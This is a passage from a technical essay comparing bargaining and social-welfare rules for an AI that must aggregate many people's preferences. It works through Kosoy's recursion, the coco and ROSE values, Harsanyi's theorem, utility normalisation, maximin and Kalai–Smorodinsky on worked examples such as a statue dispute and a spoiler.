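One commenter preferred to use each person's maximin payoff as the baseline and worried that Kosoy's method makes it acceptable for people to disappear. Kosoy replied that non-existence is just one of the outcomes the method considers, and happens only if enough people want it strongly enough. That reply is too reassuring, because in her own example a single spoiler is enough to give every selfish person some chance of not existing. Kosoy did agree that it might be better to give less weight to preferences about how other people should live.

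The commenter also compared the method to the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of a joint project by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the group could form. Both methods use smaller groups, but Kosoy pointed out that the Shapley value assumes people can transfer utility to each other, and hers doesn't.

Kosoy then suggested the version in which everyone exists throughout and the AI optimises for only some of them. This avoids having to say how much someone values a world in which they don't exist. But she noted that a disagreement point can now be worse than death for some people, because a smaller group may consist of their enemies. Kosoy still considered the method resistant to threats, because it gives nobody a reason to harm people. The disagreement point doesn't depend on what each person could do to the others if talks failed. But a sincere wish to harm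 others does affect it, so someone could gain by acquiring such a wish or convincingly faking one.

The recursion is also hard to compute, because it requires a solution for every possible smaller group, and a hundred people with different preferences form about 10³⁰ groups. Treating people with the same preferences as interchangeable, as in the examples above, makes the calculation manageable.

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) also solves smaller groups first, but uses the results as constraints. It still measures gains from ordinary individual disagreement utilities, and it excludes any outcome that a smaller group could reject to make all its members better off. Suppose three people can earn 12 together and nothing alone, and two of them could earn 6 as a pair. Everyone gets 4, because the pair would get only 3 each by breaking away. If the pair could earn 10,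 they would reject 4 each, because breaking away would bring them 5 each. The pair breaks away only if both gain, so it is enough for one of them to get 5, and the other two people get 3.5 each.

Vohra and Ray read this as a "pragmatic ethic" of staying as close to equality as possible without driving any group away. Their theorem, like Nash's, assumes that everyone can gain, so it doesn't cover two directly opposed people whose fallback is a real outcome.

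### The coco value and the price of a threat

Kosoy's recursion ignores what people could do to each other, but other methods use this to set the fallback. One is Kalai and Kalai's coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which splits a two-person game into a contest and a joint project. Each player gets half of the largest total payoff, and the winner of the contest takes half of the winning margin from the loser. Kalai and Kalai show that, for two players who can pay each other, the main solutions based on threats all give this answer.

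Kohlberg and Neyman have an example in which the first player can wreck everything.

| | Second player goes left | Second player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First player works | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| First player wrecks | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Without an agreement, the first player would work and the second would go left, for payoffs of 1 and 5, which add up to the largest possible total, 6. In the contest, the first player's payoff minus the second's is −4 or −2 if the first player works and 0 if the first player wrecks things, so the contest is worth 0. Each player's coco value is therefore 3, and the second player pays the first 2 not to wreck anything.

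If the first player loses 1 by wrecking when the second goes left, the contest is worth −1 and the values become 2.5 and 3.5. An older method of Shapley's, based on what each side can guarantee itself, gives 3.5 and 2.5 in both cases. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer the newer method because it accounts for the harm a threat does to the person making it.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor thinks the coco value gives people a terrible incentive. If you find a way to hurt someone that costs you nothing, and they would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the coco value entitles you to $500. You get the money without having to carry out the threat, and you get more if the threat is worse.

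Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution with five properties, one of which is that an extra option never makes a player worse off. Diffractor would give up that property. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option would make the driver worse off. We might pay someone who was unavoidably about to hurt us, but that doesn't justify paying someone who has other options.

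Diffractor first suggested a fallback in which each player does what is best for themselves, given what the other does. The players could coordinate through a shared random signal, much as drivers use traffic lights, as long as neither could gain by ignoring it. They would then divide any further gains equally. But a game can have many such fallbacks, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one or to extend the idea to larger groups. A commenter objected that players are free to commit to any policy, including driving straight on, so a threat needn't be a bluff. The commenter also noted that people could gain by changing their preferences before bargaining began.

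### Harsanyi's extension to many people

Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, extended Nash's treatment of threats to groups of any size. The version for people who can pay each other is the method used to value the regulator's position. It is based on a hypothetical contest between each possible coalition and everyone else.

Without money, the method uses the rates at which people's utilities trade off against each other. It starts from an efficient outcome and finds how much utility one person would lose if another got slightly more. It uses these rates to put everyone's utility on a common scale, then works out what each person would get if they could make payments on that scale. If this matches the starting outcome, no payments are needed and the outcome is a solution.

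Bill and Jack's exchange passes this test. On the scale that gives each man a gain of 1, their total is already the largest possible. Either can refuse to trade, which leaves both with 0, so neither has an advantage in the contest. The total should therefore be split equally, and it already is. In ordinary bargaining problems like this one, Harsanyi's solution is the same as Nash's. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) gives a set of conditions that only Harsanyi's solution satisfies. For larger groups, a problem may have more than one Harsanyi solution.

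Applied to humanity, the method would set everyone's share by imagining a fight between each possible alliance and the rest of the world. Diffractor thinks adopting such a rule automatically is a terrible idea. Kosoy was not convinced that there is a problem, even though she had designed a method that ignores threats. She argued that people's utility functions already include their empathy for others, which removes some of the ugliness. She also thinks morality reflects a bargain that people have already reached, so imagining these fights feels like discarding existing agreements. Her defence works for threats between people who care about each other, but much less for threats from a spoiler, who has no empathy.

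### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players and money, suppose one player commits to a move first, knowing that the other will respond selfishly. The first mover can pay the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. The most that the first mover can keep after this payment is their extractable surplus. If T is the largest total payoff and E₁ and E₂ are the two players' extractable surpluses, then

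$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}T + \tfrac{1}{2}(E_1 - E_2), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}T - \tfrac{1}{2}(E_1 - E_2)$$

This has the same form as the coco value, but each player's ability to hurt the other no longer counts in itself. In the game with the wrecker, E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 5, so the values are 1 and 5. The players would get these same payoffs without an agreement, so the wrecker gains nothing from being able to wreck everything.

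The difference between the two methods is clearest when one person can do $1,000 of harm to another, who can respond only by paying.

| What doing the harm is worth to the person threatening it | Payment under the coco value | Payment under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| −$200 | $400 | $0 |
| $0 | $500 | $0 |
| $10 | $505 | $10 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the ROSE value, the victim compensates the other person for the pleasure that person gives up, however much worse the harm would be for the victim, so someone who makes threats purely to get money receives nothing. In the last row, the two people are directly opposed about the harm, and the methods give the same result.

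The ROSE value can give little to people who help others. A commenter imagined a baker who has already made bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice owes the baker about a cent, because the method treats withholding the bread like any other threat. If the bread is worth $4 to her, the coco value would give the baker $2. The commenter suggested that the baker agree on a price with Alice before buying the ingredients.

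For larger groups, the method averages over every possible order of the players. In each order, earlier players extract surplus from later ones, and each later player keeps the rest of what they add to the total. Diffractor proved that this gives each person at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. Giving everyone a button that destroys other people's utility without hurting whoever presses it doesn't change anyone's value.

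Conditional threats still work to some extent. A player can gain by choosing an action that hurts the other player unless that player gives in, but the payment depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how much the victim would suffer. For games without money, Diffractor uses the same kind of exchange rates as Harsanyi. Diffractor has not proved that a solution always exists, and some problems have several solutions.

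When two people are directly opposed, the ROSE value is always the minimax value. In the earlier example, where Ann guards the statue and Ben tries to remove it, Ann's extractable surplus is 0.48 and Ben's is 0.52. The statue survives with probability 0.48, as it does under Nash's threats, and better tools would still help Ben.

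## The case for adding utilities

Adding utilities would remove any advantage Ben gets from better tools, because a sum doesn't depend on what would happen without an agreement. As Garrabrant points out, moving someone's zero changes every option's total by the same amount, so a utilitarian needs to know the size of each person's units but not where their zero is. The calculations below are original unless credited.

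If Ann's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1, their total is 1 whether the statue stays or goes. The two of them cancel out, and other people's preferences decide. Cara therefore gets her project, which is worth 100 to her, and a side effect that moves Ann up by 0.01 and Ben down by 0.01 makes no difference. With ninety-nine people who want a policy x to be high and a spoiler who wants it low, the total is

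$$99x + (1 - x) = 98x + 1$$

which is largest at x = 1, whatever the status quo. The spoiler cancels out one of the ninety-nine, and the other ninety-eight get their way.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from conditions on a group's preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use two:

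- Rationality: the group, like each of its members, has a utility function and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.
- Unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If one lottery is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the group prefers it.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with every weight positive:

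$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example about fruit. Two people like bananas best and coconuts least, and each cares only about their own fruit. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, the first person rates an apple at *a* and the second rates a strawberry at *s*. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.

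1. Suppose a coin toss gives the first person an apple and the second a strawberry on heads, and coconuts to both on tails. Compare this with a toss that gives only the first person their apple on heads and only the second their strawberry on tails, with a coconut for the other. Each person has a 50% chance of the better fruit either way, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too.
2. The group's utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for the two results. Since coconuts for both are worth 0, the apple and strawberry together must be worth as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.
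3. The first person is indifferent between an apple and a chance a of a banana. If the second person gets a coconut regardless, the group is indifferent too. The apple is therefore worth aw₁ to the group, where w₁ is its utility when only the first person gets a banana. By the same reasoning the strawberry is worth sw₂, and the total is aw₁ + sw₂.

This proof assumes that we can change what one person gets without affecting the other, which is impossible when two people are directly opposed. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but they may leave the weights undetermined. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato fixes the weights up to a common multiple by requiring that, for each person, some choice matters to them and to nobody else. Ann and Ben have no such choice.

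Even when the weights are unique, they depend on the group's preferences, so a designer can't use the theorem to choose them. Harsanyi thought we have to act as if we could compare people's utilities, much as a rational person acts as if every hypothesis had a probability, even without enough evidence to calculate it. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a sum of these utilities may not be a sum of well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces more total utility than giving one of them 10 and the other none, although the total well-being is the same.

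According to *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a rational AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum could make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population. This argument uses a weaker form of unanimity, in which the AI must prefer A to B only if every person does. It also needs at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. The essay's defence of this assumption is that even terrorists care a little about something other than the opposite of what you want. But if a spoiler's preferences are the exact reverse of Ann's, the two agree about nothing. The weaker condition then never applies, so the AI could even refuse Cara's project, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's condition still requires.

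### The larger side takes everything

The drawback of adding is clearest when Ann and Ben are the only stakeholders. The group's utility is then

$$w_1u + w_2(1 - u) = w_2 + (w_1 - w_2)u$$

where u is Ann's utility. With equal weights, every outcome ties. If Ann's weight is 1% larger than Ben's, she gets everything. No weights make a compromise better than both extremes.

When 90% of people want one thing and 10% want the opposite, adding utilities gives the majority its way for certain. It would do the same for a majority of 51%, even though maximizing the product of gains would give the other 49% a 49% chance of getting their way.

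A utilitarian can reply that people who don't know which side they will be on should prefer that the majority always wins. Someone with a 90% chance of belonging to the larger bloc then has a 90% chance of getting what they want, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% under the 90/10 lottery. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, proves a more general result for a society that must choose one rule for a long series of randomly generated problems. If each person is equally likely to end up in any role each time, and the problems come from a certain class of distributions, adding utilities gives everyone the highest expected utility. This is a good argument for groups whose majorities keep changing, but it gives a religious minority that loses every time no reason to accept the rule.

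Adding utilities protects minorities better than voting does when the majority doesn't care much. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines a 51% majority who think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt everyone else as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that would beat every other in a vote would hurt the minority. Suppose the AI adds the utilities of a hundred people, and the persecution raises each majority member's utility by 0.01 and lowers each victim's by 0.9. The gains total 0.51 and the losses total 44.1, so the AI leaves the minority alone. But if the two sides are directly opposed about everything, and we scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, both sides appear to care equally, and adding gives the same result as majority rule.

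### Scaling from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds the utilities across people. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive it from Harsanyi's conditions and anonymity, the requirement that it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. They credit Dhillon and Mertens (1999) with an earlier derivation, but note that it doesn't cover people with identical or opposed preferences.

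Opposed preferences are central to Peitler and Schlag's proof, which starts from options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. With two people, this is the dispute over the statue. Suppose the group preferred to keep it. By anonymity, the group would still prefer to keep it if Ann and Ben swapped preferences. But the swapped problem is the original one with the labels "keep" and "remove" exchanged, so if labels don't matter, the group should now prefer removal. To avoid this contradiction, the group must be indifferent, which makes Ann's and Ben's weights equal when each person's utilities are scaled from 0 to 1.

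We also have to decide which options set the scale. Arrow proved that no rule for ranking options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Peitler and Schlag avoid this result by letting context matter, scaling utilities either over the options now available or over every option possible in that kind of situation.

Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's utility scale runs from 0 for the worse of these two options to 1 for the better, x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers the possible deaths of the other four children, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins. Peitler and Schlag recommend the wider scale for policymaking and the narrower one for bargaining.

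Scaling can also reverse a decision between groups who want opposite policies. In another of their examples, a monopolist would charge students $20 and adults $35 if the law allowed different prices, and would otherwise charge everybody $30. Consumer surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. On the 0–1 scale, a person's utility is 1 if the price only covers costs.

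| Policy | Each student | Each adult | Total consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | $71,250 |
| One price | 0.06 | 0.33 | $82,500 |

Adding dollars favours charging students and adults the same price. Adding scaled utilities does too if students make up less than about 29% of the customers, but it favours different prices if there are as many students as adults.

A wide scale is dangerous when somebody wants an atrocity. The fanatic described earlier values a lesser punishment for the other ninety-nine people half as much as the maximum. For each victim, the maximum is R times as far below Heaven as the lesser punishment. On a 0–1 scale, the lesser punishment therefore lowers each victim's utility by only 1/R and raises the fanatic's by 0.5. Maximizing the sum imposes it for certain once R exceeds 198, whereas maximizing the product of gains over the random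 dictator does so only once R reaches about 9,800. With Yudkowsky's numbers, R is 101 and adding gives everyone Heaven, but if the AI could imagine a Hell twice as bad, adding would impose the lesser punishment.

### Equalising variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively prefer to scale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from a person's mean utility. They write mostly about giving each moral theory an "equal say" when someone is unsure which is true, but they expect their arguments to be relevant to comparisons between people too.

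They reject scaling from 0 to 1 because it ignores everything between the best and worst options. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that ranks telling a lie as the worst option. Scaling from 0 to 1 makes a lie as bad under the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are under utilitarianism, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Equalising variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence because that theory puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale.

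For a directly opposed pair, both methods give the same answer. Suppose there are ten policies, and Ann values nine of them at 1 and the tenth at 0, while Ben values the nine at 0 and the tenth at 1. Critics of 0–1 scaling mentioned the last two methods in the table to show there were other ways to treat people alike.

| What we make equal | Ann's utilities multiplied by | Ben's utilities multiplied by | Result |
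|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | All ten policies tie |
| Variance | 3.33 | 3.33 | All ten policies tie |
| Best minus average | 10 | 1.11 | Any of Ann's nine |
| Average minus worst | 1.11 | 10 | Ben's one |

MacAskill and colleagues reject the last two methods because they favour one of two preferences that are mirror images of each other. They also prove that if we recalculate any of these scales for each decision, we can end up choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They therefore prefer to calculate the scale once, over all the decisions that might arise, and accept that this is much harder in practice.

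### Who gains influence

If utilities have no fixed scale, people can gain by exaggerating theirs. Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* notes that when we divide items by adding up reported utilities, anyone who reports the highest number for every item gets them all. Garrabrant's Cookie Monster would get the same result without exaggerating. In the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem and CEV, the essay's author suggested multiplying the monster's utilities by a small number to address such worries.

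Scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 does this automatically. If Cookie Monster needs a hundred cookies to be fully satisfied and everyone else needs one, a cookie is worth 0.01 to him and 1 to each of them, so the others get their cookies first. This scale favours people who are easily satisfied. Ann can't gain by exaggerating against Ben, because she already gives her favourite outcome 1 and his favourite 0.

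If we scale everyone's utilities to have equal variance before adding them, a person can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose a policy has 101 evenly spaced settings, and Ann and Ben want opposite ends, with their utilities changing evenly in between. If both are honest, the gap between each person's best and worst settings is 3.43 after scaling, and every setting has the same total utility. If Ann claims that only her favourite setting is worth anything to her, her reported utilities vary less, so the scaling multiplies them by more. Her gap grows to 10.1, and her favourite setting has the highest total. With only three settings, the same lie would make Ben's favourite win.

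Cederborg imagines someone called Bob who sincerely wants one exact successor AI to take control and considers every other outcome equally worthless. Ordinary people have huge numbers of options they would find nearly perfect or nearly as bad as possible. Cederborg argues that after we equalise variance, Bob outvotes billions of them, even if they all consider his choice the worst possible outcome.

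If there are N equally weighted options, scaling makes Bob's favourite worth about √N more to him than the rest. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly, the scaled gap between the best and worst options is about 3.5. Bob therefore outweighs eight billion such people once N exceeds about 8 × 10²⁰. Cederborg describes a family of AI designs in which each person's delegate gets anything from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, which allows about 10⁴⁰ designs with just two people. Weighting options by their probability wouldn't prevent this, because Bob's exact favourite would be extremely improbable.

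A 0–1 scale gives Bob no more influence than anyone else. For an AI that serves many people, that is a strong reason to prefer this scale to equal variance, despite the trouble it causes Sophie. As Cederborg notes, a person choosing between moral theories considers far fewer options than such an AI, and an outcome is rarely better under one theory because it is worse under another.

### Can a rational group prefer a coin toss?

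When everyone can gain, the product of gains respects unanimity, but it violates Harsanyi's other condition, that the group be rational. Peitler and Schlag prove that neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fits any rational group preference. When Ann and Ben's disagreement point is (0, 0), both rules choose only a fair coin toss, so the group must strictly prefer the toss to either result. A rational group can't do this, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two results' utilities and can't be higher than both. Peitler and Schlag say this is well known and applies to any rule that requires equal expected utility for everyone in a symmetrical problem.

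As an alternative for bargaining, they propose choosing the outcome x that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(x) - d_i}{m_i - d_i} \quad \text{subject to } u_i(x) \ge d_i \text{ for every } i$$

where mᵢ is the most that person i could get without anyone falling below the disagreement point d. Pivato defends the same rule. If Ann and Ben's disagreement point is (0, 0), this rule allows a coin toss, but it is equally happy to keep or remove the statue. If the fallback is a real outcome on their line, the rule returns it, as the Nash rule does. This version of adding therefore brings back the disagreement point, along with the spoiler's veto.

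Others think a group can have a good reason to prefer the toss. If Ann and Ben have equal claims, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving one of them what they want, even though the totals are the same. They reject the assumption that a group must judge a lottery only by its possible results. According to Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, this criticism began with the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, and Sen developed it in 1970.

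One difficulty for Diamond's view arises after the toss. If the result is to keep the statue, a group that strictly prefers tossing to keeping it should toss again, and so on for ever. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben has already had his fair chance. This answer makes the group's preferences depend on what might have happened as well as on what can still happen.

A utilitarian could instead count fairness as part of the outcome. If Ann and Ben would each get an extra 0.05 utility from a fair procedure, the toss totals 1.1 and the alternatives total 1. But this works only because both want a fair procedure, so they aren't directly opposed about everything.

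In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a commenter imagined one agent that wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn 90% of it into staples. Each would have a 30% chance of winning a war. An AI that mustn't leave either agent worse off than war would has to prefer a fair lottery to both certain outcomes, so it can't be rational in Harsanyi's sense. Someone suggested tossing a coin first and then building a rational AI to pursue the winning goal. The commenter agreed that this would technically work, but found it unsatisfying because the agents would have to choose the lottery themselves, and the resulting AI wouldn't embody their joint preferences.

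When two sides are equally matched, every option has the same total utility, so a utilitarian has no objection to a coin toss. The disagreement matters in practice when the sides are slightly unequal, such as 51 to 49, because adding utilities then rules out a lottery that Diamond's supporters could still consider fair.

### Zero and negative weights

Demski's suggestion of giving the spoiler zero weight fits some versions of Harsanyi's theorem. Pivato explains that the weights can have any sign if the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are. If the group must also consider an option at least as good whenever every member does, no weight can be negative, but zero is still allowed. Zero is ruled out only if the group must prefer any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, because every weight must then be positive.

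Reducing the weight of one spoiler among a hundred people usually makes little difference. With the spoiler's weight at 1, 0 or −1, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 98, 99 or 100 to total utility, so the AI sets x to 1 in all three cases. The weight matters only in close cases. If raising x also lowered other people's total utility by 98.5, the AI would raise it with a weight of 0 but not with a weight of 1.

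The weight given to a spoiler's utility has a much larger effect on the rest of the spoiler's life. Most people who want to thwart others also want ordinary things, such as food. An AI that gives their utility zero weight has no reason of its own to feed them, and one that gives it negative weight has a reason to let them starve.

If a spoiler's preferences are the exact reverse of Ann's on everything, a weight of −1 on the spoiler has the same effect as an extra weight of 1 on Ann. Her neighbours might reasonably ask why she should count twice. The reversal is also symmetric, so a designer can't tell from the utilities alone which of the two to discount.

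## The case for putting the worst-off first

A designer who can't decide how much weight Ann and Ben deserve could instead ask which of them would end up worse off. The maximin rule chooses the outcome x that maximises

$$\min_i u_i(x)$$

If Ann's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1, the lower of the two is highest when both are 0.5, so under maximin a coin toss decides the question of the statue. Every option has the same total utility, so adding utilities produces a tie, while maximin ranks the coin toss strictly first. The calculations below are original unless credited.

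Maximin compares only the lowest utilities, so it ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5, 1) equally. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. Garrabrant describes this as repeating the maximin rule for those who can still gain, without letting anyone fall below the minimum already reached. Shenoy and Martin find the idea in a 1971 book by the philosopher John Rawls. Leximin still can't settle the statue dispute if the council won't toss a coin, because each option leaves one person with 0 and the other with 1.

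### People who can't opt out

Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, wealth, sex or religion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then arrange inequalities of income, wealth and power to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

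Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, defended maximin, which puts the worst-off first, as a standard of fairness. He defended it separately from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and called the two "very different things". The rule for uncertainty might appeal to cautious people, who prepare for the worst because they could turn out to be anybody. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that people in that position should maximise expected utility instead. He also argued that maximin would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in any way, including those who merely have good health or artistic talent.

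*The Strains of Commitment* sets out an argument from Rawls that doesn't depend on people being cautious. Whoever agrees to a principle must be prepared to live under it, even if they do badly. Adding utilities puts no limit on what one person may have to bear for the others, so nobody could accept it in good faith if it might impose a burden they would find intolerable. Rawls also stressed that we can't opt out of belonging to a society. Someone living under an AI's decisions may have no way out either, and a higher total gives them little reason to accept a terrible outcome.

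Critics often object that an agreement nobody made can't bind anyone. Rawls answered that the thought experiment only helps us work out what we already believe about fairness. That may satisfy Ben, but a fanatic who doesn't share those beliefs has no reason to accept the result.

The argument from intolerable burdens supports a minimum standard more clearly than it supports maximin. Losing a dispute about a statue is tolerable, and once everyone's situation is tolerable, the argument gives no reason to keep raising the lowest utility however much others lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a family of methods that maximise total welfare subject to limits on harm, with maximin as a special case. In the dispute between ninety-nine people and a spoiler over a policy x, total welfare is highest at x = 0.9 if everyone must get a utility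 of at least 0.1. Raising that minimum to 0.5, the highest level everyone can have, produces the maximin result of x = 0.5.

### Equal gains and equal shares

Two bargaining rules apply the maximin idea to gains over the disagreement point d. The equal-gains or egalitarian solution, from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, maximises the smallest gain:

$$\max_x \min_i \bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)$$

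The rule from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, compares each gain with the most that person could have gained. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$$\max_x \min_i \frac{u_i(x) - d_i}{m_i - d_i}$$

where mᵢ is again the most that person i could get without anyone falling below d. Both rules exclude outcomes that leave anybody below d.

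*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) compares these rules with Nash's in a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They must agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1 on the country's imports from the EU. The EU wants it low, the country wants it high, and both get a payoff of 0 if the talks fail.

| EU's utility | Country's utility | Nash tariff | Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff | Equal-gains tariff |
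|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − t | √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2(1 − t) | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last row describes the same preferences as the first, with the EU's numbers doubled. Only the equal-gains tariff changes, because that rule counts a unit of one side's utility as equal to a unit of the other's. Its advantage is that new options never make anyone worse off. Rescaling doesn't affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but with two people, only new options that leave one person's best possible gain unchanged are guaranteed not to hurt the other.

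An example from Kapeller and Steinerberger shows why someone might prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to Nash's. One person can get any utility x up to 1, the other can then get up to 1 − x/2, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). Nash's rule chooses (1, 0.5), which gives the first person all of their possible gain and the second person half of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses about (0.73, 0.63), which gives each person two-thirds of their possible gain.

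For Ann and Ben, the three rules agree. Suppose their disagreement point is (0.6, 0.2), which leaves 0.2 to share.

- Equal gains gives each of them 0.1, for a result of (0.7, 0.3).
- Ann could gain at most 0.2, by leaving Ben at 0.2, and Ben could gain at most 0.2, by leaving Ann at 0.6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them half of that, which is also (0.7, 0.3).
- Nash's rule, as before, gives (0.7, 0.3) too.

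The same reasoning works for any disagreement point d below the line, because the amount left over is also the most that either person could gain. If d is on the line, all three rules select it. A designer who replaces the product with either alternative therefore still has to choose d.

Demski and a commenter discovered how much the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on d in the same exchange that produced the consensus spoiler. In Demski's example, two people can each pick up a dollar, and the second can also take the first person's dollar if the first leaves it. The first can therefore get at most $1 and the second at most $2. With d at zero for both, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first person 67 cents and the second $1.33, while Nash's gives each a dollar. Demski doubted that readers would find the Kalai–Smorodinsky result more appealing.

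The commenter replied that Demski had chosen the wrong disagreement point. Each person can pick up their own dollar, so d should be ($1, $1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then gives each of them $1. Demski agreed that this was a good point. The commenter admitted that choosing d is harder for an AI with many users, because it isn't clear what each user could do alone, and suggested using a random dictator or an equal division of resources as the disagreement point.

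Threats also remain a problem. Demski considered two people splitting a dollar, one of whom can destroy $20 of the other's money at no cost to themselves. If the disagreement point d includes that threat, Nash's rule gives the threatener the whole dollar, and so does the equal-gains rule when gains are measured in money. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the threatener 95 cents.

### How one opposed pair affects everyone else

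When two blocs want opposite things, maximin gives each a 50% chance of getting its way, whether the split is 90% to 10% or eight billion people to one. Aziz and colleagues think it acceptable to ignore the size of each group when a club has to offer all its members some important training, but not when a broadcaster divides its airtime between languages.

The number of people on each side can matter again if the designer knows only how people rank the options. Language models are usually trained on this kind of data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people typically say which of two answers they prefer, which doesn't reveal how bad the other one would be for them. *Optimal Voting* (2026) studies voting rules that give an option points for its position in each voter's ranking. As the number of randomly generated voters grows,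 the best of these rules on average for the worst-off person is the veto rule, which elects the option that the fewest people rank last. In a large electorate, the worst-off person is almost certainly someone who ranked the winner last, and the more such people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is very badly off. With only two options, the veto rule is the same as majority voting, so the 90% would win. But the theorem assumes random voters rather than two organised blocs, and it gives no reason to abandon the coin toss if we know that everyone cares equally.

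At least one of Ann and Ben always has 0.5 or less, so once everyone else has 0.5, maximin gives no weight to improving the others' lives further, even if a project would raise a million of them from 0.5 to 1. Leximin favors the project because it breaks ties in the minimum by comparing the people above it.

Leximin gives Cara her project too, even if we measure gains from Ann and Ben's fallback of (0.6, 0.4). The gains are (0, 0, 100) with the project and (0, 0, 0) without it, so the two options tie under maximin. But if the project also moves Ann up by 0.01 and Ben down by 0.01, the lowest gain becomes −0.01 and leximin rejects the project. Leximin therefore favors helping other people only when doing so doesn't shift the balance between Ann and Ben.

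### Roth's result for three or more people

The original Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was stricter than the formula above, because it required everyone to get exactly the same share of their best possible gain. Roth showed in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that this can leave everyone with nothing. His example has two opposed people and at least one bystander. In a version with Ann, Ben and Cara, Cara wants the council to make a decision and doesn't mind which.

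| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the statue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each person could get at most 1, so equal shares mean equal utilities. But in any lottery over these outcomes, Cara gets as much as Ann and Ben combined, so all three can be equal only if they all get 0. The strict rule therefore selects the no-agreement outcome, although a coin toss would give them (0.5, 0.5, 1).

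Maximising the smallest share, as in the formula, selects the coin toss here. But this rule can rank two outcomes equally even when one is better for people above the minimum. Imai (1983) addresses this in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* by applying leximin to the shares.

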